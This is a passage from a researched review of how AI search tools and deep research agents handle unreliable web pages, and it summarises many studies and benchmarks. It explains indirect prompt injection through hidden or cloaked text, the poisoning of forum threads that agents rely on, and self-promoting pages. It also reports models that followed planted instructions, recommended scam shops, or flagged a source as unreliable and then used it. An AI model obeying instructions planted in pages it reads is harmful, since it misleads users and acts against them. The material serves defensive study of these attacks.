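| Layout | Advertisements don't obstruct the text | 0.46 |

The freshness scores are the least reliable, with an average error of almost one point. Errors on new pages may be larger than those in the table, because the team tuned the model on the same 45 pages it used to measure the errors.

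GPT-5 had the highest overall score and came first on six of the eight measures. Its lead was largest where it could choose between similar pages based on their publishers, and Jin and colleagues suspect that it screens sources internally. Grok 4.1 Fast came second. Gensee, one of the AI search tools, came third because its results were highly relevant, although they scored lower on ownership, author and reputation. One of the researchers also works for Gensee's developer. Perplexity's Sonar Pro was among the three lowest-scoring systems and had the worst score for neutrality, 3.62, compared with 4.55 for GPT-5. Errors on individual pages are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

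The search tool mattered at least as much as the model's reasoning. In an experiment with DeepSeek models, a version that did not reason step by step did better with a good search tool than a reasoning version did with a weaker one. The best systems also cited very different pages from the ones Google ranked highest, so the 4.3% share of content farms in Google's results is a poor estimate of how often these systems cite them. However, Jin and colleagues counted only the pages in the final list of citations, and a page that a model read but did not cite could still have influenced its answer.

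Most of these measures assess signs of trustworthiness, but a page can show those signs and still be wrong. For example, a law firm's outdated article on Colorado's AI law might lose points only for freshness, the measure on which the scoring model made its largest errors.

### Machine-written pages

Language models have made it very cheap to fill a site with articles. The Pew study's 10% estimate covers English-language web content in general. The share in search results could be higher or lower, because search engines don't pick pages at random.

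*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) describes a way to measure how the share of AI-generated content varies across the web. The researchers divided the sites in Common Crawl's archive into six groups by PageRank, a measure of how central a site is in the web's network of links. They included every site from the most central group and a sample from the others, then drew pages at random from each site. They tested five programs that detect AI-written text and used two of them on the sampled pages. They then weighted the results so that the mix of languages, text lengths, site types and PageRank groups matched the archive as a whole.

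If central sites have less AI text than other sites, search results can contain less of it than the archive as a whole, because search engines tend to favor sites with many links. Suppose, with invented numbers, that central sites hold 10% of the archive's pages, and that AI text appears on 5% of their pages and 30% of all other pages. Then 27.5% of the archive's pages contain AI text. If 80% of search results come from central sites and the engine otherwise ignores who wrote a page, only 10% of the results contain AI text.

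AI text is not always unreliable. The main measure in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* includes pages that a person wrote and an AI system edited. In *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, Abu-Fadel (2026) edited an article that an AI system had drafted. Google's spam policies prohibit publishing unoriginal content across many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, "no matter how it's created", so they cover human writers as well as language models.

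### Copies instead of originals

Some low-quality pages contain good reporting that someone else wrote. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a February 2025 test by the Tow Center of how well eight AI search tools could identify a news article from an excerpt. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all. They chose only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results.

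The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 had the highest, at 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its answers. More than half of the answers from Gemini and Grok 3 contained broken or invented URLs.

Even when a tool found the right text, it sometimes cited a copy. Perplexity had an agreement with the Texas Tribune, but its paid version cited republished copies of the Tribune's articles for three of ten excerpts, and its free version cited an unofficial copy for one. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a USA Today article, although USA Today blocked ChatGPT's crawler. Blocking a crawler therefore doesn't keep an article out of AI answers if another site republishes it.

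Even an exact copy of a newspaper article may keep an error that the newspaper later corrects, and nothing prompts the model to look for the original. An unofficial publisher could also change the text. In either case, the reader sees a citation to a site that did not do the reporting and whose operators may know nothing about it.

The test used each excerpt only once, and few people ask a chatbot to identify an excerpt. Its error rates are also out of date, because the tools have changed a great deal since early 2025. However, licensed and unlicensed copies still circulate.

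### Pages written to be recommended

Site owners have long designed their pages to rank higher in search results, a practice known as search engine optimization. Many now also try to get their pages into AI answers, which marketers call generative engine optimization. For this to work, the search engine must return the page, and the model must then use its claims. A page that ranks products and names a winner can make both steps more likely, because it matches the words of a question like "What is the best accounting software?" and supplies a ready-made answer.

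Companies have exploited AI search by publishing lists of the best products in their field and ranking themselves first. PPC Land reports that search specialists noticed such lists in AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, as early as May 2025. One of them, Lily Ray, called the tactic "remarkably simple". In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the reporter Thomas Germain mentions a study of questions about the best product or service of some kind. For about 44% of them, ChatGPT cited a list in which a company had ranked itself first.

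These lists are deceptive because they present an advertisement as an independent comparison, but they aren't necessarily false, since the company may make a good product. A person who opens the page can see whose site it is and discount the ranking. AI answers often omit whose site the ranking came from, and according to Germain, people rarely follow the links to check.

Nestaas and colleagues studied a more aggressive form of manipulation, writing web pages that led AI search services from Bing and Perplexity to promote particular products and disparage competing ones. They compared the resulting contest between sellers to a prisoner's dilemma. Each seller gains from manipulating the model whether or not its competitors do, but if all of them do it, their efforts cancel out and the recommendations get worse for everyone.

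On May 15, 2026, Google updated its spam policies to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine, according to SEO Sherpa's *Google Just Closed the AI Search Loophole*. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* calls this a clarification of existing rules. Google can lower an offending site's rank or remove it from its results. This indirectly benefits models that use Google's results, but models that use another index depend on that engine's rules. Google must also detect the manipulation before it can act, which is difficult when a biased list looks much like an honest one.

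### Borrowed reputations

A deceptive page can rank higher if it appears on a site that people trust. Google generally presumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its site. Advertisers exploit this by paying established sites to publish their material. Google's policies give the example of an educational site that hosts payday loan reviews, which an outside company wrote and also placed on many other sites. Other advertisers buy the expired domain of a charity or school and use its old reputation to promote medical products or casinos.

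How Google treats such pages now depends on where the search takes place. Its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced different enforcement in the European Economic Area after discussions with the European Commission. Google can penalize the offending pages by hand elsewhere, but within the area it can only separate them from the rest of the site, so that they no longer benefit from the site's reputation. A developer with servers in Virginia and Frankfurt could therefore get different results for the same query.

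Attackers can exploit a trusted site's reputation more easily if the site accepts public contributions. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) reports that many different searches by deep research systems return the same few Reddit threads, Wikipedia entries or forum posts, especially for financial, medical and shopping questions. An attacker who identifies such a page and adds text to it can influence reports on a group of related questions without having to predict the agent's exact queries or move a new site up the rankings.

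Because of this concentration, an agent can run many searches and still rely on few sources. If 20 searches lead to the same forum thread, the agent has read only one person's claim. A filter that admits only well-known sites would not help if the thread is on one of them.

### Subjects that few pages cover

If nobody else has written about a subject, a false page about it may be the only match, and the search engine will rank it first even if the site has almost no reputation. A false page about a popular subject competes with thousands of accurate ones.

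Germain demonstrated this in February 2026 by publishing an article on his personal website that ranked the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists, with himself in first place. The article, which took him about 20 minutes to write, cited a South Dakota contest that never took place. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT repeated the claim within a day, while Claude did not. Another of his articles invented traffic officers famous for their skill with Hula-Hoops. When his interviewer from Scientific American searched for them during the conversation, Google's summary presented two of them as real.

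The test was easy because its subject had no established pages to compete with; Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data showed no search interest in it. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later tried to take the title with her own article but failed. Germain thought this was mainly because several other pages by then mentioned his victory, including his BBC article explaining that he had made it up. A page that exposes a false claim repeats many of the claim's words, so if a system gives too little weight to context, the page can strengthen the impression that the subject is real.

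A false belief about hot dogs will harm few people, but the same weakness matters more for a small company, a new medical product or a local lawyer, about which only a handful of pages may exist. Germain found AI answers that relied on a fake study of a medical product and on sponsored financial advice. New laws are also poorly covered at first. In the days after Colorado's governor signed the replacement act, a false page about one of its minor provisions would have had few other pages to compete with.

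Marketing companies have run larger tests with invented businesses. For *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Ahrefs invented a brand called Xarumei and asked AI systems 56 questions about it, many of which contained false assumptions. Two ChatGPT models answered 53 or 54 correctly. Perplexity got about 40% wrong, partly because it confused Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi. Ahrefs then published an official FAQ for the brand and three false sources that contradicted it. According to PPC Land, the ChatGPT models cited the official FAQ in 84% of their answers.

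A model can also do well in such a test without judging any evidence. Claude used none of the test pages and kept replying that Xarumei did not exist. A critic, Montti, argued that this could also count as a failure, since a real new company would get the same reply. Claude's resistance to the hot-dog story may have a similar explanation, but the reports of that test don't show whether it read and rejected Germain's page or never found it.

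ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that in another experiment, by the marketing agency Fractl, AI models recommended a fictional company in up to 100% of test runs. About half of the recommended brands changed when the researchers repeated a question. Ahrefs sells tools for search optimization and Fractl sells marketing, so both benefit when companies worry about their image in AI answers. Invented brands are an extreme case, because a real business usually has customers, records or reviews that predate the false page.

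### State propaganda

A propaganda network can fill a gap in coverage by publishing the same false story on hundreds of pages across many sites, often in several languages, before reliable news organizations have written about it. Anyone who then searches for the story's distinctive details will mostly find the network's pages. The sites can have an effect even with few human readers if search engines and AI companies crawl them.

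The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of sites that republish pro-Russian claims. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false stories from the network in 33% of their answers. Its broader audit that August found false claims in 35% of answers, up from 18% a year earlier. Over that year the chatbots stopped declining to answer, so some of the increase came from questions they would previously have refused.

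A test in the summer of 2026 produced much better results. NewsGuard's researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran or Russia had promoted since December 2025, and the US broadcaster NPR put them to six chatbots and four search engines. Every chatbot identified the false assumption in a question about why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. Abu-Fadel reports that the chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the stories and failed to challenge them in 12 of 180 answers, or 7%. The search engines failed on 18 of 120 results pages, or 15%.

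The search engines had the easier task, because their results failed only if every relevant link on the first page gave false information. But questions with a false assumption are hard for a search engine, because pages that share the assumption tend to match the question's wording. A chatbot can read the same pages and use a correction in one of them to reject the question. The difference between 7% and 15% is uncertain, because all the systems answered the same 30 questions and a few difficult ones could account for much of it.

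The AI summaries above the search results debunked most of the stories but failed more often than the ordinary links. Performance varied widely between companies. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and were mostly wrong. DuckDuckGo's were in between. A search company may use a smaller model for its summaries to save time, or give it fewer pages to read, but the test could not show whether this was the cause. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the responses NPR counted as failures still gave useful context.

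Several differences besides better models could explain why NPR found a much lower failure rate than NewsGuard's earlier audits did. NewsGuard presented each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. A chatbot that wrote a false article on request could fail even if it could identify the story as false. The August audits also covered more than state propaganda, and every audit used different stories. The figures therefore can't show how much the chatbots improved between 2025 and 2026.

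The amount of reliable coverage a story has received also makes a difference. Abu-Fadel describes a study by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers in which models rejected 93% of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had examined, compared with 76% of the others. Fact-checkers may choose stories that are easier to disprove, so their articles may not explain the whole difference. A correction also helps only if a model finds and uses it, and Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organization, found that several models gave it misinformation both before and after it had published corrections.

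Chatbots that reject a false story can still misreport where it came from. In NPR's test, Meta AI attributed a claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The claim came from a video that imitated the magazine.

### Fake shops

Scammers set up fake shops to steal customers' money or payment details. They copy a real brand's name, design and product photographs, and offer large discounts. The copied text also makes the site a good match for searches about the brand. A model that relies mainly on a page's words may struggle to tell the copy from the original, because the most reliable difference is the web address.

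In September 2026 the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from 151 brands, whether the brands shipped abroad and which regional sites they had. It collected 6,795 answers in two rounds. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

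These figures include answers that warned the user about the site. Of the answers that contained a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% advised against it. ChatGPT warned users most often, in 24% of its answers with risky sites. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) found a risky site in about 9% of all answers, so the chatbots recommended one in roughly 5% of answers.

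The risk was greatest where reliable pages were scarce. Risky sites appeared in 16% of answers to questions about regional shops and international delivery, and chatbots sometimes invented regional sites for brands that had none. Perplexity once described an unrelated site as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its products were genuine. Well-known brands had about half as many problems as smaller ones.

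Podqi has a commercial interest in these results because it sells services that find and remove counterfeit products and fake websites. Comcast's *Inside the AI Engine Taking on the Global Infringement Explosion* reports that Podqi took down more than 100 fake sites for one clothing brand. This work gives Podqi experience in recognizing such sites but also a reason to define the problem broadly. Its category of risky sites included sellers of suspected counterfeits and abandoned web addresses that scammers could buy later. Podqi also chose the questions itself and did not measure how many people followed a link or lost money. The share of answers with risky sites fell from 12% to 7% between the two rounds in September, so any single figure can go out of date within weeks.

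Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* used a narrower definition, counting only links to sites that attackers controlled at the time, and found a much lower rate. The security company asked AI search assistants how to reach various brands' accounts and online services, and collected 2,905 answers containing 20,706 links. Malicious links made up 0.28% of the total and appeared in 1.7% of answers. If they had been distributed independently, at about seven links per answer, they would have appeared in 2.0% of answers, so they were only slightly clustered here. Netcraft also sells protection against such sites, and its questions were about logging in rather than shopping.

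After the British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley stopped operating independently, scammers copied its website, and some of the copies appeared in ChatGPT's shopping results (Android Authority, *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores*). The scam-checking service Ask Silver also found copies of the homeware retailer Dunelm's website. *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites* (Shah, 2026) reports that the fake shops offered discounts of up to 80%, took customers' payment details and delivered nothing.

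Anna Jones of Ask Silver suspected that someone had "poisoned" the data ChatGPT uses by planting fake pages in it. That is possible, but a simpler explanation would also fit, and it wouldn't require anyone to interfere with the model's training. An ordinary search for the brand can return the copies if the real site is gone or ranks badly.

### Instructions hidden in pages

Besides giving a model false information, a deceptive page can try to change what the model does. In indirect prompt injection, someone puts instructions in a web page, and a model that reads the page may follow them as if the user had given them. For example, the instructions could tell the model to recommend a certain product, leave out a competitor or send information from the conversation to another site.

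The attack is possible because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's question and the retrieved pages as one sequence of text. Special markers show where each part begins and ends, and training teaches the model to give more authority to the developer and the user than to a web page. But the model has only learned this priority, and no technical barrier enforces it. Ordinary software can store a web page as data without executing it, but a language model has to interpret the page to use it, and in doing so it also interprets any instructions the page contains.

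A deceptive page may look normal to a person who visits it. Site owners have long used hidden text, such as white letters on a white background, to influence search rankings, and Google's spam policies prohibit it. A program that extracts text from a page's code can pick up this text even though visitors cannot see it. The policies also prohibit cloaking, in which a site shows one version of a page to search engines and another to people. An attacker could do the same to an AI company's crawler, and a developer who opened the page in an ordinary browser to investigate a strange answer would see only the harmless version.

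Attackers can plant instructions on pages they don't own, including pages on sites with excellent reputations. Hackers sometimes add text or entire pages to legitimate sites, and the owners may not notice. Forums and comment sections let anyone add text without hacking. A model may still receive an instruction after it has been removed from the site, because the AI services that Chen and colleagues tested could reuse an old copy of a page for a day or more.

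Comparing facts between pages offers little protection against hidden instructions, since an instruction need not make any factual claim. Even if all the other pages agreed on the effective date of Colorado's law and the model reported it correctly, the model could still obey an instruction to add a link to a fraudulent legal service. The potential harm grows with what the system can do. A chatbot that can only write text might give a bad recommendation, while an agent with access to the user's email or payment accounts might act on the instruction before the user has read anything.

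## What models do with an unreliable page

A false page in the search results does no harm if the model ignores it or relies on better evidence. To measure how often that happens, researchers plant a page they know is unreliable among the results and check whether its claim appears in the answer. When an agent fails this kind of test, better search can fix the problem if the agent never found a page that contradicts the planted one, but not if it found one and still gave the wrong answer.

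### One planted page among real results

Dong and colleagues built SafeSearch, a benchmark of 300 test cases. Each case has an innocent question, instructions for writing an unreliable page, and a checklist describing the harmful answer the page is meant to produce. There are 60 cases for each of five risks: misinformation, hidden instructions, advertising, prejudice against groups of people, and dangerous advice. One question asks which antivirus program is best, and another asks for a pesticide recipe that uses household chemicals. The researchers checked that real search results alone did not produce the harmful answers.

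For each question, the system takes Google's top five results and adds the planted page at the end. A language model writes this page and dates it to the day of the test, so it is newer than anything the tested model learned in training. A language model then checks the tested model's answer against the checklist. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the harmful result appears. When two of the researchers graded 200 answers by hand, they and the model all agreed on 95% of them.

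The benchmark covers 17 models and three search designs. In the simplest, which this section calls fixed search, the system searches for the user's exact words and gives the model the results. In the second, the model writes its own queries and can search up to three times. The third is a deep research system that divides the question into parts, searches for each and decides whether to search again. The table shows the attack success rates for GPT-4.1 mini, in percent.

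| Design | Hidden instructions | Dangerous advice | Misinformation | All five risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed search | 88.9 | 87.9 | 96.7 | 90.5 |
| Model chooses its searches | 79.4 | 75.6 | 90.6 | 77.8 |
| Deep research | 9.4 | 60.6 | 77.2 | 57.4 |

GPT-4.1 mini with fixed search had the highest overall rate in the study, at 90.5%. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini had rates of 18–19% with fixed search and about 5% when they chose their own searches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, when it chose its own searches. Models that reason before they answer generally did better than those that don't.

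Misinformation did the most harm on average. With fixed search, it succeeded 73% of the time across all models, compared with about 55% for hidden instructions. GPT-5 never followed a hidden instruction when it chose its own searches. The difference is probably because AI companies can train models to discount instructions in web pages but not facts, since models search to find facts. Some of the misinformation questions also concern products that appear to be invented, such as a migraine drug called Neurozap, so no real page could contradict the planted one.

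These rates don't show how often search agents fail in normal use, as Dong and colleagues warn. Every case contains a bad page, and the researchers kept a case only if its page had already misled Qwen3-8B, a small model. Other choices made the test easier for the models. Each case had only one planted page, it came last, and the model that wrote it wasn't told to be persuasive.

Users would have had trouble noticing the harm. When models chose their own searches, a language model rated how helpful their answers seemed, and the average was 92.2 out of 100 with the planted page and 91.4 without it.

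### More results and more searches

With fixed search, attacks succeeded more often when the model received fewer results. Each additional real page adds text that competes with the planted page. But adding results to a real search also makes it more likely that at least one of them is bad. At the 4.3% share of content farms mentioned earlier, going from five independent results to ten raises the chance of including at least one from 20% to 36%. Doubling the list would then reduce total harm only if it cut the attack success rate by more than about 45%.

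Additional searches helped more, but only when the system forced the model to make them. Dong and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini a budget of three, six or nine searches, and either let it stop early or required it to use the whole budget. The table shows the attack success rates in percent.

| Design | 3 searches | 6 searches | 9 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model chooses its searches, may stop early | 74.6 | 74.0 | 74.3 |
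| Model chooses its searches, must use all | 49.9 | 43.7 | 36.7 |
| Deep research, may stop early | 63.2 | 58.3 | 57.0 |
| Deep research, must use all | 59.4 | 56.4 | 46.2 |

A larger search budget made no difference to a model that could stop early, because it usually stopped after too few searches to benefit. When both designs had to use the whole budget, the simpler one outperformed deep research, so much of deep research's advantage in the first table came from using more of its budget.

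The planted page appeared only in the first search, so all later results were real. On the open web, later searches can also return bad pages, especially on subjects that few reliable sites cover. Extra searches would help less in those cases.

### Changed answers to health questions

Dong and colleagues also ran a smaller test without planting anything. They put 1,000 yes-or-no health questions to a search agent based on Qwen3-8B, with and without search. They focused on obscure questions without a settled answer, which are more likely to bring up poor pages. Search changed the agent's answer to 46 questions. They read these answers and found that the model had often become more accepting of risky or unproven treatments on the basis of personal stories or low-quality sites.

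The test shows that ordinary search results can make a model's advice worse. However, the 4.6% figure measures changed answers, not errors. Some of the changes may have been improvements, and others may have happened by chance, since a model can give different answers to the same question. The figure also leaves out any cases where bad pages reinforced a wrong answer without changing it.

### When the truth is harder to find than the lie

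In the SafeSearch tests, nobody controlled what the real pages contained. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) avoided this problem by having GPT-5 write four small imaginary webs with a total of 15,476 articles on 77 sites. The people, companies and events were invented, so models could not know about them from training. The researchers also removed any question that GPT-5 answered correctly without search in at least two of four attempts, which left 587 questions. Several accurate articles supported each true claim, but no single article contained a complete answer.

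The agent could search and read articles for up to 100 rounds. In half the runs, the first search returned a false article at the top of its ten results. This one article reduced accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2% for GPT-5, from 48.4% to 16.7% for o3, another OpenAI reasoning model, and from 27.2% to 3.8% for GPT-4o.

The models searched about as much with the false article as without it. GPT-5 used its tools an average of 6.45 times per question without the article and 6.61 times with it, and it remained confident in its wrong answers. More searching did not always prevent errors. In one run, GPT-5 used its tools 162 times to build a timeline of new regulations and still put the events in the wrong order.

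People using the same search tool answered 98% of a sample of questions correctly without the false article and 93% with it. The sample was small and came from only one of the four webs, and the researchers had told participants that the world was invented, which may have made them more careful. Still, the result shows that the available articles contained enough information to answer the questions.

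GPT-5 got 35% of the questions wrong even without the false article, so it often failed to find or combine the evidence. Adding the false article lowered its accuracy by 47 percentage points. This drop is harder to interpret, because GPT-5 may have stopped searching before it found the accurate articles, or it may have read them and still based its answer on the false one.

*DRNoise* (2026) describes a benchmark that makes this distinction more clearly. Its 100 tasks use business records that researchers wrote by hand. One task asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate on March 31, 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. An agent can work out the answer, Brindle Components, from certificate and delivery records, and a second set of records leads to the same answer. The false page is a short trade review that directly names another supplier, Orison Fabrication.

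The table shows results for five models in the same search system. The last column shows how often each model gave the planted answer when the false page was present, counting only tasks that the model solved without that page.

| Model | Correct without false page | Correct with false page | Solved tasks that switched to the planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
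| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

Qwen3-32B mostly failed to reconstruct the answer. The other four could usually do so, but they replaced the correct answer with a ready-made one when a page contained it. The size of the effect also depends on the search system. In a different system, MiroFlow, the false page lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 48 points instead of 66.

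A formula in *DRNoise* separates the two kinds of failure. Let $r$ be the probability that an agent that has seen the false page finds enough evidence to refute it before it stops searching. Let $\delta_0$ be the probability that it gives the false answer without this evidence, and $\delta_1$ the probability that it does so with it. The overall probability of the false answer is then

$$d = (1-r)\,\delta_0 + r\,\delta_1.$$

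Suppose an agent finds the evidence 60% of the time, and gives the false answer in 95% of cases without it and 50% of cases with it. Overall, it gives the false answer 68% of the time (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.50). Even if it judged the evidence it found perfectly, it would still be wrong 38% of the time, because it would often stop searching too early. Finding the evidence every time, with no improvement in judgment, would lower the rate only to 50%.

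An agent that always judges evidence correctly once it has it can still often fail to refute a false page because it stops too early. If the refutation takes $m$ steps and the agent stops before each one with probability $s$, it stops too early with probability $1-(1-s)^m$. With five steps and a 20% chance of stopping before each, that is 67%.

In the search logs, agents that gave the false answer tended to search less and see fewer of the relevant records. But some gave it even after a search had returned text that clearly refuted it.

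### Recognizing a bad source without acting on it

*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) removes the search problem by placing all the documents in the model's input. The documents describe invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters. GPT-4o wrote them in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction, and each had a web address to match its supposed source. The tested models had instructions to ignore untrustworthy sources.

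In the first task, an unreliable document was the only one that answered the question, so the model should have said it did not know. In the second task, a reliable and an unreliable document gave slightly different figures. For example, the encyclopedia article gave an agency's annual budget as $11 billion, and a short story about a woman seeking care for her son gave it as $9.5 billion. In the third task, the model had to write a factual summary without using anything found only in the unreliable document. The table gives error rates in percent when the unreliable source was fan fiction and the reliable one, if any, was the encyclopedia.

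| Task | GPT-4o | o4-mini | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction only | 99.8 | 96.7 | 99.8 | 71.3 |
| Conflicting figures | 24.3 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Summary | 29.5 | 33.5 | 48.7 | 6.7 |

The reasoning models nearly always chose the encyclopedia's figure over the story's. With the same instructions, they repeated the story's figure when they had no better source. When asked, they could also say which source was more reliable. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro noted in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source, but then included in its summary a grant program that appeared only in the fan fiction. Ahdritz and Kleiman found that the model often gave such a warning early in its reasoning and lost track of it later.

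Some errors are less serious than others. In a version of the second task with real news articles, the researchers paired Reuters reports with articles from unreliable sites and inserted a conflicting detail, such as the color of somebody's shirt. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error rate of 24%, but this included the 22% of cases in which it answered "I don't know", so it seems to have chosen the unreliable article's version only about 2% of the time. Those refusals were too cautious, since the model identified Reuters as the better source, but they would not have misinformed anyone.

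An answer can also repeat a doubtful claim with a warning, which is safer than repeating it as fact. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) grades responses by recording separately which answer a model gives and whether it warns the user that the search results may be unreliable. Just writing "according to the search results" doesn't count as a warning.

### Rank and timing

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested whether models simply trust the top search result. If models do, developers could reduce the danger by ranking pages better. For each of 100 research tasks, the researchers wrote a false conclusion and documents supporting it. They ran two open-source deep research systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three language models each. They counted a report as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion, not if it quoted or rejected it.

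The position of the false documents in the search results made almost no difference to how often reports adopted the false conclusion. On average, 66.2% of reports adopted it with the documents at the front, 65.5% with them spread through the list, and 64.5% with them at the back. None of the six combinations of system and model varied by more than 6 percentage points.

This result agrees with SafeSearch, in which Dong and colleagues moved the planted page to the front or middle of the list. The success rate of attacks on GPT-4.1 mini changed little, although it was highest with the page in first place. Shah and Ozgur suspect that models rely too heavily on the top result, but they tested no other position. The large drops in their study could come from the presence of the false article rather than its rank, so they don't contradict the other two studies.

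Rank probably matters more when it determines which pages the model reads. The fixed-search system in SafeSearch gave the model the text of every result, whatever its rank. Other agents see only titles and short extracts and choose which pages to open. *HoH* also showed that the order of passages can greatly affect how well small models handle outdated information.

Models differ greatly in which pages they open. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) describes tests that add accurate pages about a question similar to the one the agent has to answer. Extracts from these pages appeared in the search results in all 100 runs examined for each of two models, but Tongyi Deep Research opened at least one of the pages in 74 runs and Gemini 3 Flash in only two. On the benchmark these runs came from, the added pages lowered Tongyi's accuracy from 69.3% to 52.0%, while Gemini lost only 3.3 points from a similar starting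 score. Opening fewer of the pages may explain Gemini's smaller loss, but the two models also differ in other ways. Across all the models and benchmarks, adding these accurate pages lowered accuracy by an average of 5.9 points.

Timing had a much larger effect than rank in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues. The system adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the false documents entered before the research began, 44.2% when they entered during the research, and 85.5% when they entered just before the system wrote its report. Later searches can push aside or contradict a false claim that enters early, but a document that arrives at the end goes almost directly into the report.

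The two systems differed mainly at the early stages. When the documents entered before the research began, WebThinker adopted the false conclusion in 27.7% of reports and DeerFlow in 53.3%. WebThinker divides the task into narrower questions, compresses what it finds and drafts the report section by section, so it has more chances to lose a false claim. DeerFlow passes retrieved documents to the report writer more directly. When the documents entered just before the writing, WebThinker did slightly worse, at 87.7% against DeerFlow's 83.3%. Its early advantage therefore probably came from losing the false material during the research rather than detecting that it was false.

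This explanation also fits the SafeSearch result that additional searches reduce the harm from a page in the first search. The agents in the Synthetic Web saw the false article first too, but they did not respond by searching more, and no single accurate article offered a complete answer to replace the false one.

### The number of false pages

In the two open-source systems, the first false document had most of the effect. None of their reports adopted the false conclusion without a planted document, while 54.7% did with one, 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five. By contrast, the share for Google's Gemini Deep Research doubled from 27% with one document to 54% with three and then leveled off. Google's system does not let outsiders change its search results, so the researchers supplied the documents as local files alongside its web search. The system may treat user-supplied files as more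 trustworthy than web pages, so these figures may not apply to pages it finds itself.

In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented 540 false claims, including one that the electronics company Xiaomi had released a wristband called the Smart Band Rowan. In one experiment, they gave Qwen3-8B ten search results and replaced varying numbers of real pages with fabricated ones. The model accepted 4.1% of the claims without any search results, 88.1% with one fabricated page among the ten, and at least 98.0% with five or more.

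The nine real pages in this experiment offered little protection because none of them mentioned the invented thing. They might describe other Xiaomi wristbands, but they could not show that the Rowan did not exist. The fabricated page was the only evidence about the Rowan itself, so the 88.1% figure does not measure what happens when real pages contradict a false one. The experiment does resemble what happens when someone asks about an obscure product.

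The same difference may explain why the number of results mattered in SafeSearch but not in a related experiment by Yu and colleagues, where acceptance hardly changed when agents saw ten results instead of three. SafeSearch's additional results came from a real search for the user's question, and many of them probably offered a competing answer. If so, a developer gains little by adding pages on the same subject unless they offer a competing answer.

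Repetition can still persuade a model that doubts a single page. In most of the experiments by Yu and colleagues, groups of agents exchanged messages and published articles for one another to find. In one run, an agent using GPT-5.5 found a single article about the Rowan and judged the independent evidence insufficient. One round later, it received a message from another agent that had accepted the claim, and its search returned three articles about the wristband. The agent then accepted the claim and published its own article, although all the evidence came from one fabrication.

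### What makes a page convincing

Zhu and colleagues wrote versions of each false document in different styles and attributed them to institutions of high, medium or low authority. The table shows the percentage of reports that adopted the false conclusion. The style comparison used high-authority institutions, and the authority comparison used documents that looked like academic papers.

| Version of the document | Open-source systems | Gemini Deep Research |
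|---|---|---|
| Academic paper | 61.0 | 54 |
| Blog | 53.0 | 41 |
| News article | 44.0 | 34 |
| Social media post | 37.5 | 28 |
| High-authority institution | 61.0 | 54 |
| Medium-authority institution | 57.7 | 46 |
| Low-authority institution | 46.2 | 8 |

Preferring papers and respected institutions makes sense when the paper format and the affiliation are genuine. Here a language model had generated both the text and the institutions' names, so neither the format nor the affiliation was evidence of quality. Anyone can format a web page like a paper. Gemini Deep Research was much better at discounting institutions of low authority, but this would not help against a page that falsely claimed to come from a more respected one.

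The models could detect the deception when that was their only task. Zhu and colleagues kept a false document only if five models with search access all judged it misleading. Three of those five also ran DeerFlow and WebThinker, where they adopted the documents' conclusions while writing reports. This resembles the gap in the SMeL Test between models' stated assessments of a source and their use of it. However, the checking models could also search specifically for evidence against each document, which the research task did not require.

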